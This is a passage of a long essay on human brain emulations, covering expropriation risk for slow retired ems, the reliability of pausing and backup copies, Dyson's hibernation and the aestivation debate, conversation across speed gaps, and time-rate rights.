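Clara's income depends on people who think a thousand times faster than she does and could take her investments. Hanson thinks they might not, by analogy with retirement today. Working people could kill the retired and take their savings. He says they don't, partly because they are fond of some of them, and partly because robbing retirees would endanger the laws, banks and courts that everyone else relies on. In the *Introduction* he applies this to the em era, when the strong would still need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and those institutions could also protect the weak.

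Hanson uses the argument for biological humans as well as for slow ems, since in his scenario humans can no longer earn a wage and live on investments too. The argument protects slow ems better than it protects humans. In the passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson concedes that workers today expect to retire, while no em expects to become a human. A working em may well expect to become a slow em, however. If she voted to take Clara's savings, she would put her own at risk, and she would need them within a few subjective decades. Many retirees would also belong to her clan, all the copies of one original person, which Hanson expects ems to trust more than people now trust their families.

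Even this argument has weaknesses. A spur has no retirement to protect. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might work better, which would give Clara a thousandth of a worker's vote. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he reports that many in an audience of retired people still believed that only empathy stops others from robbing them. A commenter replied that robots could easily tell themselves apart from humans and organise against them on that basis. Ems could organise by speed in the same way, especially if those at each speed formed a separate class.

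The hardest doubts to answer concern time. The reviewer on Hardcover points out that ten years of retirement at a hundredth of the usual speed would require institutions to stay stable for what workers experience as a thousand years. Some financial promises have lasted for centuries. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left money to Boston and Philadelphia, part of it to stay invested for two hundred years, and both funds lasted until the 1990s. A working em would experience two hundred years in 73 calendar days. Other promises have ended suddenly, as when the Bolshevik government cancelled Russia's state debts in 1918.

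Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the property of biological humans, and concluded that the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That requires about 100 generations in a year. At s = 1,000, a human year contains 1,000 subjective years, so each generation would last only ten. With generations of 25 years, the chance is 18 percent, and if a generation means a whole career of a century, it is 5 percent. Caplan's 0.5 percent is an illustration with no evidence behind it. He doesn't expect the seizure himself, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile people, whose ems would be no serious threat.

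Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than telling people not to worry, and that he could give few guarantees. In a second post on Econlib, Caplan pointed out that Hanson hadn't disputed the arithmetic, and asked whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why.

Even if Caplan's figure applied to slow ems, slow retirement wouldn't be a mistake, because a 40 percent chance of loss per year is a hazard of 0.51, far below a return of 8.3. The return is the weaker part of the plan, and Caplan disputed that too. He argued that zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that any city or nation that cleared the obstacles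 could quickly dominate the rest. Caplan replied that faster growth meets more and more obstacles.

If ems did double the growth rate and no more, Clara's money would take about 7½ years to double.

| Money doubles every | Chance of losing everything in a year | Chance of surviving one doubling | Expected life on the return, compared with spending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 18% | 98% | 41 times as long |
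| month | 40% | 96% | 16 times as long |
| 7½ years | 40% | 2% | about a fifth as long |
| 7½ years | 0.27% | 98% | 35 times as long |

Clara is still better off living slowly if only one of Caplan's objections is right. If both are right, as in the third row, she should spend everything at once.

The fourth row shows a possible answer for Hanson. He chose a working speed of 1,000 times human speed because the economy changes so quickly that slower workers would find their skills out of date. In an economy that took 7½ years to double, a century-long career would fit into one doubling at about 13 times human speed, so workers would have little reason to run at 1,000. They would then live through about 13 subjective years in each objective year. With the same 0.5 percent risk per generation of 25 subjective years, the yearly chance of losing everything falls to 0.27 percent, and slow retirement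 is worthwhile again. This assumes that the danger grows with the subjective time of the working population. A war between biological governments, for example, wouldn't become rarer if ems ran more slowly.

Clara also has to trust whoever runs her. In his talk, Hanson compares this with care homes, which don't always give the care they promised when relatives aren't paying close attention. The problem would be worse for a slow em. If she spends ten minutes reading a statement from her retirement home, a staff member working at s = 1,000 has a week to prepare for her questions.

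She could pay for a fast copy of herself to inspect the home, and Hanson expects ems to use spurs for auditing. In this model an hour of experience costs the same at any speed, so an hour-long inspection every day would take about 4 percent of her income, but the staff would live through almost three years between inspections.

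## Pausing to reach a later time

Clara experiences a little of every year by running slowly, but an upload who pauses experiences nothing of the years in between. Suppose an upload called David wants to see the year 2526. While he is paused, five centuries pass as quickly for him as an hour would, and he pays only for storage. In effect he travels to the future, and if he dislikes 2526 he can pause again to go further, but he can't go back.

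In Iain M. Banks's science fiction, the people of the Culture, a rich galactic civilisation, have this option. They normally live for about four centuries, but Banks writes in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that some "go into Storage". Some ask to wake when times are more interesting, or less. Others wake every decade, century or aeon, at exponentially growing intervals, or only when something very different seems to be happening. The archived ems in Hanson's scenario, who wake now and then to look around, have chosen the simplest of these arrangements.

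### How a pause works

Any step in pausing and restarting David can go wrong. An operator saves his state, records the condition for waking him, and stores the file. A custodian then checks the file from time to time and restarts him when the condition is met.

If David runs on thousands of chips, each must save its part of him at the same simulated moment, or the file will combine pieces of his mind from different instants. Before wiping the chips, the operator should check that the file matches the data on them.

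The wake condition can be a date, an event or somebody's decision. A date needs only a reliable clock, but a person or program has to judge whether an event has happened. If the condition is "when there is a cure", for example, it is unclear whether a treatment that helps half of patients counts. The event may also never happen, so David would be wise to add a latest date. A decision by the custodian can account for things David didn't foresee, but he then depends on the custodian's judgment and honesty. Who may make that decision is a matter of consent.

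An article on digital permanence in Communications of the ACM warns that a storage medium may be destroyed, or that the records may survive but no longer be accurate. To guard against both, it recommends keeping many copies, isolated so that one disaster can't affect them all, and monitoring them. The codes that reveal changes in David's file should be stored apart from it, since anyone able to alter both could hide the change. If he encrypts the file to protect it from thieves, losing the key is as bad as losing the file.

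To restart David, the custodian needs the stored file, the program that turns one state into the next, a machine that can run it, and money. Running him would cost $80,000 an hour by the 2026 estimate, so he would soon be back in storage if he woke with no funds. The custodian should also keep the stored file until David is running properly, so that a failed restart doesn't destroy him.

Waking at growing intervals avoids some of these dangers. If David wakes after one year, then two more, then four more, and so on, his tenth waking comes after 1,023 years. His thirty-fourth comes after about 17 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. Each time he can inspect the storage, move to a better custodian or change the wake condition. He wakes most often in the early years, when he knows least about how well the arrangement works.

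### Reasons for waiting

The easiest case is pausing until an event with a known date. Venus will next cross the face of the Sun in December 2117, and an upload who wants to watch can set a timer to resume then.

An upload could pause during a long journey. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, but the trip would seem instantaneous to an upload that paused at departure. An upload could also travel as a radio or laser signal if a receiver and a computer were already in place at the destination. Sending 3.5 petabytes at a gigabit per second would take about 11 months, and the signal would take a little over four years to arrive.

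Pausing to get through a bad period is risky when the same trouble could destroy the stored file. A war, for example, threatens the buildings where uploads are stored, and a paused upload can't flee or argue. Pausing suits troubles that don't endanger the file, such as a few years of very expensive computing.

An upload might also pause to wait for a cure, either because the scan copied early dementia or because the emulation has a fault that nobody can yet repair. Suppose the cure has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving in any year, which makes the average wait 200 years, and the file has a 0.1 percent chance of being lost in any year. The chance that the cure arrives before the file is lost is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. If there is only an even chance that a cure is possible, this falls to 42 percent. If no cure is possible and David has set no latest date for waking, he will never wake.

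Of the reasons to pause, waiting for cheaper computing depends most on money. Suppose David has $100 million, which buys 52 days of life at $80,000 an hour. Storage on the 2026 estimate costs $96 an hour, or about $840,000 a year. If the price of running him halves every ten years and he waits for thirty, he will have spent about $25 million on storage, and the rest will buy about ten months. Ignoring interest, he gains nothing by waiting longer once his money falls to about $12 million, because a year's storage then uses up about 7 percent of it, as much as he gains from a year's fall in prices. The whole example depends on the assumption about prices, and memory prices rose steeply in 2026.

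### A 500-year pause

With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and a single copy, David's chance of waking after 500 years is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent.

A second copy in another place helps if the dangers to the two copies are independent. Each has a 39 percent chance of being lost over the period, so the chance of losing both is about 15 percent. The custodian can reduce the risk much further by checking the copies and replacing any that have been lost. With yearly checks, David is lost only if both copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of one in a million per year, or one in 2,000 over the whole pause.

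| Arrangement | Chance of waking after 500 years |
|---|---|
| One copy | 61% |
| Two independent copies, never replaced | 85% |
| Three independent copies, never replaced | 94% |
| Two independent copies, checked and replaced every century | 96% |
| Two independent copies, checked and replaced every year | 99.95% |
| Three copies replaced every year, a tenth of the hazard strikes all at once | 95% |
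| Three copies replaced every year, half of the hazard strikes all at once | 78% |
| Any number of copies, all of the hazard strikes all at once | 61% |

In the last three rows, some or all of the hazard affects every copy at once. If a tenth of the hazard is shared this way, no number of copies can raise David's chance above e^(−0.05), or 95 percent. Once he has two or three well-kept copies, he would gain more by putting one under a different government, or with a company that uses different software, than by adding another to the same system.

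Sandberg and Armstrong's *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012) calculates how many copies a person would need to have some chance of surviving forever. With any fixed number the chance is zero, because given endless time all the copies will eventually fail together. But the number only needs to grow as fast as the logarithm of time. At David's hazard rate, one more independent copy for every tenfold increase in time is enough, which means six copies after a million years and nine after a billion.

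They also give a formula for copies that are only partly independent. If a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate and each copy has a chance μ of being lost in a given period, the chance of losing all M copies in that period is

μ^(1 + (1 − r)M)

If five of ten copies are always lost or kept together, they count as one, so the exponent is 6. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that in practice the main dangers will be those common to all the copies, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, or the chance that a large collection of backups attracts terrorists.

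### Dyson's hibernating society

One proposed use of pausing is to live forever on a limited supply of energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed this in *Time without end* (1979), where he considered whether life could last indefinitely in a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed, as anyone who hopes to be uploaded must, that a mind depends on the structure of a brain and not on its particular matter. He then supposed that an exact copy of a creature, adapted to a colder environment, would have the same experiences at a slower speed, proportional to its temperature.

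Subjective time u, counted in moments of consciousness of about a second each, is then

u = f × ∫ θ dt

where θ is the creature's temperature and f is one moment per second at 300 kelvin. The power it uses is

m = k f Q θ²

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Q is the information it has to process per moment, measured in bits. For a person who gives off 200 watts at 300 kelvin, Q is about 10²³. The temperature appears twice in the formula because a colder creature processes information more slowly and also spends less energy on each bit. At half the temperature it lives half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each moment costs half as much.

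The creature can't make a finite store of energy last forever just by cooling, because it also has to radiate its waste heat into space. Halving its temperature θ cuts its waste heat to a quarter, but the most it can radiate falls with θ³, to an eighth. Below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat fast enough, so it has a minimum working power, which eventually uses up any finite store.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature stops its metabolism but keeps its radiator warm, so it still sheds heat while it sleeps. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time at temperature θ, its average waste heat is proportional to g × θ², which must stay below a limit proportional to θ³. So g has to fall at least as fast as the temperature, and a society that keeps getting colder must sleep for a growing share of the time.

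If θ and g both fall in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the age of the universe, subjective time accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(−2α) and energy use falls as t^(−3α). Over endless time, a quantity that falls as t^(−p) has a finite total only if p is greater than 1. The society therefore has infinite subjective time and uses finite energy if α is greater than 1/3 and at most 1/2. Dyson chose α = 3/8.

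On that schedule, when the universe is 100 million times its present age, the society's temperature will be 0.3 kelvin. It will be awake for a thousandth of the time and, while awake, will think a thousand times more slowly than now, so its average speed will be a millionth of ours and its average power a billionth. By then its members will have experienced a span of time about 400 times the present age of the universe. Dyson estimated that keeping a society as complex as present-day humanity going forever would take about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. By the same formula, one person would need 6 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly what humanity uses in a year.

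### Alarm clocks and finite states

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that no such plan can work. They object that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which is a machine that uses energy and gives off heat, so it has a lowest working temperature too. Even if the clock used energy only when waking somebody, they say, it would eventually exhaust the supply. Every clock also eventually breaks down, and with nobody awake to repair it, the society never wakes.

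Sandberg and Armstrong's result suggests that adding spare clocks at a logarithmic rate could address the problem of breakdowns. But the number of spares needed would grow without limit, and Krauss and Starkman argue that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy, so on their assumptions the spares would eventually run out.

Krauss and Starkman's more general argument doesn't involve sleep. A finite system has a finite number of possible states. Each time it erases something or loses heat, it ends in a lower energy state than it started from, so an infinite series of such computations needs infinitely many states. A finite system could shuffle the same data back and forth forever, but they don't count that as life.

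In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson accepts that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital, but says that he is right if it is analog. A digital system has a fixed energy gap between one state and the next, and it freezes once the temperature is far below that gap. His analog example, taken from a novel by Fred Hoyle, is a cloud of dust grains that interact by electric and magnetic forces. The cloud can keep expanding as it cools, and the number of states open to each grain grows with the cloud's size, so it never freezes. In Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, Krauss describes the matter as unresolved. He and Starkman hold that quantum mechanics sets a final limit, while Dyson still hoped that some system could avoid it.

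Dyson's concession that digital life can't survive forever matters more for uploads than the dispute does. His own example of digital life is a person living in a computer, so the concession covers uploads on digital hardware. He wrote that, given the choice, he would go for the black cloud, his example of analog life, every time.

A separate difficulty is that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as astronomers found in the late 1990s. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), citing Dyson himself, says that his plan doesn't work if the acceleration continues. Such a universe has faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a creature can't get colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration. In Dyson's formulas the energy needed for a moment of experience is proportional to temperature, so it now has a minimum, and a finite store of energy allows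 only a finite number of moments. Even so, the 6 × 10²⁰ joules that were to keep one person going forever would last for at most about 5 × 10⁴² years of experience at that temperature. Krauss and Starkman suggest that their limits are of more philosophical than practical interest.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

If an upload needs less energy for each moment of experience in a colder universe, it might benefit from staying paused until the universe cools, even without any hope of living forever. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, apply this idea to whole civilisations. They suggest that we see no aliens because the advanced ones have gathered their resources and are asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer.

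Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is lower at colder temperatures. Even a civilisation with reversible computers has to erase some bits to correct errors. They argue that this takes the least energy when the heat goes into the coldest thing around, which in the long run is the background radiation that fills space. That radiation is now at about 2.7 kelvin and will fall to its minimum of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule used then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. On this reckoning, the energy in the Earth's mass alone could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

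The minimum temperature also gives the sleepers a reason to wake. If the universe cooled without limit, waiting a little longer would always be better, and nobody would ever use their resources. Clara's formula had the same flaw, since under it saving and living later was always better. Sandberg and colleagues also consider an earlier waking time, in about 270 billion years, when the background will have cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin. From then on, quantum effects rather than heat limit error correction, so further cooling helps less. The gain by that date is about 270 million-fold, far below the headline figure.

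Sandberg and colleagues also explain why an impatient civilisation might agree to wait. People usually value a distant benefit less because they have to live through the delay. A paused mind doesn't, so they argue that only the time it experiences should count as delay. On that view, the sleepers would gain an astronomical multiple of their resources in what felt like an instant. The civilisation would need good coordination, since some members would want to use the resources early, and it would have to leave machines on guard.

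The risk of loss doesn't shrink in the same way, because it builds up in objective time. On average, waiting 270 billion years for a 270-million-fold gain is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is below about one in 14 billion per year. David's rate of one in a thousand per year is about 14 million times too high. Sandberg and colleagues rely on redundant copies to survive the wait, but this works only if the copies face independent risks.

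### Why waiting may gain nothing

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel reject the physics of the argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They say that erasing bits uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

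They illustrate this with a hot object and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them produces work, which can pump the disorder from a computer's memory into the colder object until the two reach the same temperature. The background radiation plays no part, so it makes no difference whether anyone does this now or in a trillion years. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, such as those between stars and the cold space around them. A civilisation wastes its future gains only if it releases its heat into the background while the background is still warm.

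Bennett and colleagues grant that waiting would pay at a much later stage. Suppose a civilisation has evened out every difference within its own matter, leaving one store at temperature T_R, and can now exploit only the difference between this store and the background at T. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

With the store at 300 kelvin and the background at 3 kelvin, this comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background is at 0.003 kelvin, it comes to about 100,000, roughly a thousand times as much. A civilisation that uses up the temperature difference at once, and then draws on each small further drop in the background temperature, gets almost nothing beyond its first 94.

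Bennett and colleagues argue that even then, the civilisation would do better to first build a large insulated container and trap some of the background radiation in it. The contents make a second store, already colder than the first, so an engine running between the two can power more erasures without any wait. The civilisation could repeat this for as long as it found matter to build with, so it would have reason to sleep only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had exhausted it. They add that their model leaves out complications of a real expanding universe, such as the thinning of the radiation, and that these might undermine both sides' conclusions. Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of his argument was fair, though they had to build the detailed model themselves.

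None of this would help David choose a date in the next few thousand years. Present chips would use tens of millions of times more energy to run him than Landauer's limit requires, so their design accounts for almost all of his energy use. Better chips could close much of that gap at today's temperature, and he might have to wait decades for them rather than billions of years.

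## Keeping pace with biological people

David's friends grow old while he is paused. An upload who wants to stay close to biological people has to run at about their speed, so some uploads would need to speed up and others to slow down. Clara, who is retired and runs at s = 1, is slower than the ems still working at s = 1,000 but faster than Anna, who runs at s = 1/17.

How well two people can keep pace with each other depends on the ratio of their speeds, R, the faster divided by the slower. R is 17 between Anna and a biological friend, and 17,000 between Anna and a working em. Grace, describing Hanson's scenario, writes that some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were getting started on a single thought. That is only a slight exaggeration, because a thought that takes one subjective second at a millionth of human speed lasts almost 32 years for an em at s = 1,000.

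### What a conversation is like

Ten seconds of speech by the slower person lasts 10 × R seconds for the faster one, and ten seconds of speech by the faster person lasts 10/R seconds for the slower one. The last column of the table shows how long the faster person needs for a chat that takes ten minutes by the slower person's clock, if software records each speaker and replays the words at the listener's speed.

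| R | A ten-second reply from the slower person keeps the faster one waiting | A ten-second remark by the faster person lasts, for the slower one | A ten-minute chat takes the faster person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 17 | 2 minutes 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours |
| 67 | 11 minutes | 0.15 seconds | 11 hours |
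| 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 7 days |
| 17,000 | 2 days | 0.0006 seconds | 4 months |

At R = 2 the two could manage a phone call. At R = 17 the faster person spends ten minutes speaking and listening and 2 hours 40 minutes waiting, so they would probably do something else between replies, as people do with text messages. At R = 1,000 a single reply takes most of a morning, so the exchange is more like writing letters. People differ in patience, so there is no exact point where a conversation becomes impractical, but few callers would stay on the line if every short reply took more than a minute, which happens once R passes 6.

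Letters help less between people running at different speeds than they do across a long distance. A radio message to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, however long it is, so it makes sense to say a lot in each one. When people run at different speeds, the delay grows with the length of the message. Anna needs about four minutes of her own time to read a thousand words, which is over an hour for her friend, and then she has to write the answer. The only benefit of a letter is that her friend can do other things while waiting.

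The exchange feels almost normal to Anna, except that her friend never seems to hesitate. If he takes two minutes to look something up, seven seconds pass for her.

Slow messages may also cause communities to diverge. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that when messages between distant peoples took months, new ideas arose locally far faster than they could spread, and languages split into dialects. The essay estimates that this delay was more than a billion times as long as a basic step of thought, which it takes to be about a millisecond. For an em at s = 1,000, a basic step takes a microsecond, so a 17-minute wait for a reply lasts about a billion steps.

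A faster upload can keep pace with biological people by slowing down. An em who works at s = 1,000 could slow to s = 1 every Sunday for a two-hour dinner with a biological parent. The dinner would cost no more to compute than any other two hours of experience. But the em's colleagues would live through 83 days during the meal, and the em would live through about 19 years before the next one, while the parent aged by a week. A century-long career would be over after about five dinners. The em could send a copy to dinner and go on working, but the original would not share the copy's memories of the evening with the parent.

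Social pressure might also keep ems from slowing down. Hanson expects them to see slow speeds as low-status, since biological humans, retirees and the poor would all be slow, while bosses would be fast and hear news first. He thinks a brief slowdown might not hurt an em's standing much, just as visiting the countryside doesn't much hurt a city dweller's today. He also expects a few slow ems to be respected for thinking long-term and to manage capital for others.

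### Slow all year, or one day in thirty

An upload who is too poor to run at human speed full-time can't keep pace with biological people by slowing down, and has to choose how to spread a small amount of life over the year. Suppose Anna and Ben can now each afford one-thirtieth of full-time running at human speed. Anna runs continuously at 1/30 of human speed (s = 1/30), while Ben runs at human speed (s = 1) for one day in every thirty. Ignoring storage costs, both get about 12 days of subjective life a year for the same money.

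| | Anna, always at s = 1/30 | Ben, at s = 1 one day in thirty |
|---|---|---|
| A friend visits for an hour | The visit lasts two minutes | The visit lasts an hour, if it falls on his day |
| A half-hour news programme | One minute of squeal | Normal, if it falls on his day |
| Average time before a message gets attention | Under 2 days | About 14 days |
| Thirty days to answer a legal notice | One day | One day |

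Anna is always running, but she follows events less closely than that suggests. If she sleeps for eight hours of each subjective day, each night lasts ten objective days, and a message that arrives as she falls asleep will wait that long unless somebody wakes her. When she is awake, she can see a building go up or a wood change colour, but people move too fast for her to see clearly. She and Ben will both learn most of the news from summaries.

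Ben's arrangement is much better for conversation, but he can only meet people on days when he is running. If he and a friend each ran on one random day in every thirty, they would both be running on the same day only about once in 900 days. To meet more often, they would have to agree on a day, as would everyone else who lived part-time and wanted company.

On a fixed schedule, Ben would also completely miss about 73 percent of notices that expired after a week, whereas Anna would have nearly six hours of her own time to deal with one, if it didn't arrive while she was asleep. Ben could improve on this by running on call. If somebody he trusts starts him whenever a matter needs him, he can spend his 292 or so hours a year on the weddings, hearings and phone calls that matter most. This seems to be the best use of so few hours for dealing with biological people. Anna's arrangement is better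 for an upload who has nobody they trust to start them, or whose friends are all slow as well.

### Copies in Permutation City

Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) describes a society in which many uploads live as Anna does. The story begins in 2045, and even the richest uploads, which Egan calls "Copies", run 17 times slower than real time. Dividing a Copy among more computers doesn't help, because communication between them takes more time than the extra computing saves.

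Biological people can visit a Copy only by slowing their own minds by the same factor. Most relatives in the novel prefer to exchange video recordings because, as Egan writes, an afternoon with great-grandfather uses up half a week. A five-hour afternoon would take three and a half days. When one Copy talks to his biological original on a screen, he hears each sentence first as a short squeak and then as a slowed replay.

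The rich can pay to avoid much of this. One wealthy Copy employs six biological assistants, who work in shifts and have equipment that switches their minds between normal speed and his. Dead company directors keep their influence because their work can wait. They sit on unofficial boards that meet twice a year, or about every eleven days by their own clocks.

Poorer Copies can't do this. One of them, who calls himself Peer, was a marketing executive who died before he had saved enough. He runs at 1/30 speed at best, which makes conversation with the outside difficult and paid work impossible. Even if he spent his capital on running faster, he would still be too slow to employ. His speed also varies with the price of computing, which trades on an exchange in Egan's novel. When a weather-control project buys up the supply, Peer stops running for more than ten hours.

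Copies like Peer meet at Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present. A four-hour evening takes just under 3 days of objective time at 1/17 speed and 11 days at 1/67. At the slower speed, members who could have run at 1/17 fall eight days further behind the outside world and can't catch up later, since no Copy can run faster than 1/17. With a very slow guest, the evening could take months of objective time.

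The group could hold the same party more cheaply. If the slowest member can only afford to run at 1/67 speed, he could pause for 200 hours, save the money, and then run at 1/17 speed for 68 hours. He would still get his four hours with the others and pay no more for computing, and the faster members would lose nothing. The arrangement fails only for people who dislike pausing or can't afford the storage. Peer could likewise save up to meet a biological person, if the hardware could reach human speed.

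Some of Egan's Copies, called Witnesses, respond to their slowness by doing nothing except following the news, without bodies or rest. Others care less about the outside world, including members of a movement called Solipsist Nation, who treat their virtual worlds as the ones that matter. Peer joins them by running a program that alters his mind until he no longer minds having lost his old life. He says he would be content with one step of computation a year, and that Copies would be safer if they were cheaper to run. His friend Kate shares his philosophy but isn't as calm. After their ten lost hours she wants "certain minimum standards" from the outside world, because she thinks people at the margins are more likely to be sacrificed.

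### The case for time-rate rights

Kate's demand resembles a real proposal. Sandberg (2014) argues in *Ethics of brain emulations* that people who run at a very different speed from everyone else find communication difficult or impossible, and so lose social life and close relationships. He also argues that emulated people need access to real-time interaction if they are to have human rights, because those rights typically depend on dealings with other people and institutions.

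He extends the argument to "I/O rights", the rights to send and receive signals. Emulated people would need at least to communicate with each other. But events in the physical world can destroy a virtual world, which has much less power to affect the physical one. He concludes that uploads with only virtual contacts would not be equal citizens.

The futurist George Dvorsky took up the idea after hearing Sandberg speak in New York. In io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with non-digital society. He adds time-rate rights to his 2010 list, which also includes the right not to be shut down against one's will.

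Institutions run on objective time, and this is the best evidence for Sandberg's premise. A person with thirty days to appeal a decision has one subjective day at s = 1/30 and 43 minutes at s = 1/1,000. The court can't simply wait, because giving the person thirty subjective days at the slower speed would keep the other side waiting for 82 years. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that worries about the vulnerability of emulated minds are more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics, and deadlines are a clear example.

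Sandberg's argument also covers uploads who run too fast. A hearing that takes a year of objective time takes a thousand subjective years for an upload at s = 1,000. That upload can save money by slowing down or pausing for the hearing, whereas a slow upload has to pay to speed up. A time-rate right therefore costs fast uploads almost nothing apart from missed work, but it is expensive for poor ones.

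### Hanson's reply

In *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects to the expense of requiring ems to run at human speed. He compares the requirement to a law that entitles every diner to free drinks, a waiter, a tablecloth and a seat by the window. Food trucks would close, and people who wanted a cheap meal would have nowhere to buy one. Similarly, he thinks that requiring human speed of ems who would otherwise run a thousand times slower could raise the cost of their lives a thousandfold. Fewer such ems would exist, and those who wanted a slow, cheap life couldn't have one.

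He accepts that people sometimes gain when a rule removes an option, but he thinks such cases are rare and wants a specific argument for each. He finds none in Dvorsky or Sandberg. He adds that Sandberg's reasoning would also justify forbidding people to live in remote places, refuse a smartphone or go without a widely spoken language, because these choices also cut people off from others.

The figure of a thousand leaves out storage. If storing a mind costs as much as running it at 1/100 of human speed, as on one of the 2026 estimates, then going from s = 1/1,000 to s = 1 multiplies the total cost by about 92. On the estimate that puts storage at 1/6,600, the total cost rises by a factor of about 870. Most people who had chosen to run slowly because it was cheap would still be unable to afford either increase.

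But Hanson argues against a minimum speed, while Sandberg asks for access to real-time interaction, which could be occasional. Suppose the law guaranteed every upload 20 hours a year at human speed, for hearings, votes and family emergencies. If storage costs 1/100 as much as running at human speed, this would add about 21 percent to the yearly bill of an upload at s = 1/1,000, and about 5 percent to Anna's at s = 1/30. At $10,000 an hour, the lower 2026 estimate for computing, the 20 hours would cost $200,000 a year. Hanson would ask who pays for that, and neither Sandberg's passage nor Dvorsky's list has an answer.

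### Waiving the right and choosing isolation

Several commenters on Overcoming Bias thought Hanson had missed an obvious answer. One replied that a diner entitled to free drinks doesn't have to drink them. If ems could waive the right to run in real time, they could still choose a cheap, slow life, and the right would only stop people from making ems to abuse them.

The waiver answers the objection about cost, but it makes the right weaker than it looks. Landlords could refuse to rent computers to uploads who hadn't signed, and an upload with little money would sign. The right would then mainly protect uploads who were never asked to sign, such as a copy that someone made in secret and ran slowly.

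It also matters who signs the waiver. Hanson expects an em to negotiate the terms of each new life before making the copy that will live it, so the one who agrees can also look forward to continuing as the original. The prologue to Egan's novel shows how this can go wrong. Paul Durham makes a Copy of himself knowing that it will run 17 times slower than real time and can't leave its virtual home. On waking, the Copy realises that he had coped with the prospect by thinking about the man who would stay outside. He wants to stop, but finds that his original has removed the means to do it. Though fictional, the case gives a reason to let the person who has to live slowly withdraw the waiver afterwards.

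A right to withdraw has to come with money for faster computing. An upload who has agreed to s = 1/1,000 and regrets it will need some hours at a higher speed to make the case for withdrawing, since an hour's thought at 1/1,000 takes six weeks. The landlord could hold a deposit to pay for those hours. Twenty hours at human speed cost as much as more than two years of computing at 1/1,000, so the deposit would deter some people, but it is far cheaper than a permanent minimum speed.

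Another commenter replied to Hanson's remote village example that Sandberg's reasoning forbids forcing people to live there but leaves them free to choose it. Hanson comes close to agreeing in an addition to his post, where he writes that there are good reasons to stop others from forcing ems to live lives they didn't choose. So he and Sandberg could both support a rule against slowing an upload down without its consent, since the rule would remove none of the upload's own options.

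Peer became isolated because he ran out of money, not because he chose to run slowly or someone forced him to. A ban on slow running would make him worse off, because he would have to stop altogether, so Hanson's objection is strongest here. Public money for faster running would help Peer, but it would come from other people's income and so needs a separate defence. His later contentment doesn't settle whether he needs help, since he produced it by editing his mind. A waiver he signed after the editing would give a court little evidence of what he had lost.

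People can also become isolated without slowing down, if others speed up. One commenter thought Hanson was really arguing against the complaint that rich ems who run very fast shut the poor out of the places where they decide everyone's fate. On this reading, Hanson compares these ems to rich people who move to a private island, and assumes that they may do so. The comparison works for leisure but is less convincing for government, because outsiders can write to people on an island and get an answer before a vote, while slower people might not get one from fast ems in time.

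Biological people would be at a disadvantage in dealing with faster ems. If a parliament of ems at s = 1,000 allowed thirty of its own days for public comment, a biological citizen would have 43 minutes. The citizen could not pay to think faster, so the parliament would have to accommodate the slower pace. Giving the citizen thirty days would take 82 years of its members' time, unless they slowed down or paused until the answers came in.

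## Whether a person survives a pause

An em who pauses until the public's answers come in expects to be the one who wakes up. Koene (2006) points out in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* that doctors often revive patients after a few minutes of clinical death, and that people hardly ever ask whether the revived patient is the same person. He then asks what happens to identity if the gap lasts hours, or if it lasts years and the original body is gone, but he leaves the question open.

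Whether an upload survives a pause is a separate question from whether uploading preserves a person. An upload might be a different person from the human whose brain it copies and still survive every pause in its own life. If David's file stays intact for his 500 years and somebody restarts him in 2526, the remaining question is whether the person who wakes is David.

### The argument from discrete steps

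An upload running at s = 1 in steps of a tenth of a millisecond stops between steps 10,000 times a second. Anyone who thinks an upload can live for years must think it survives these stops.

An operator can make the waits longer without altering any of the upload's states.

| Speed (s) | Time from one step to the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1/17 | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1 seconds |
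| 10⁻⁶ | 1 minute 40 seconds |
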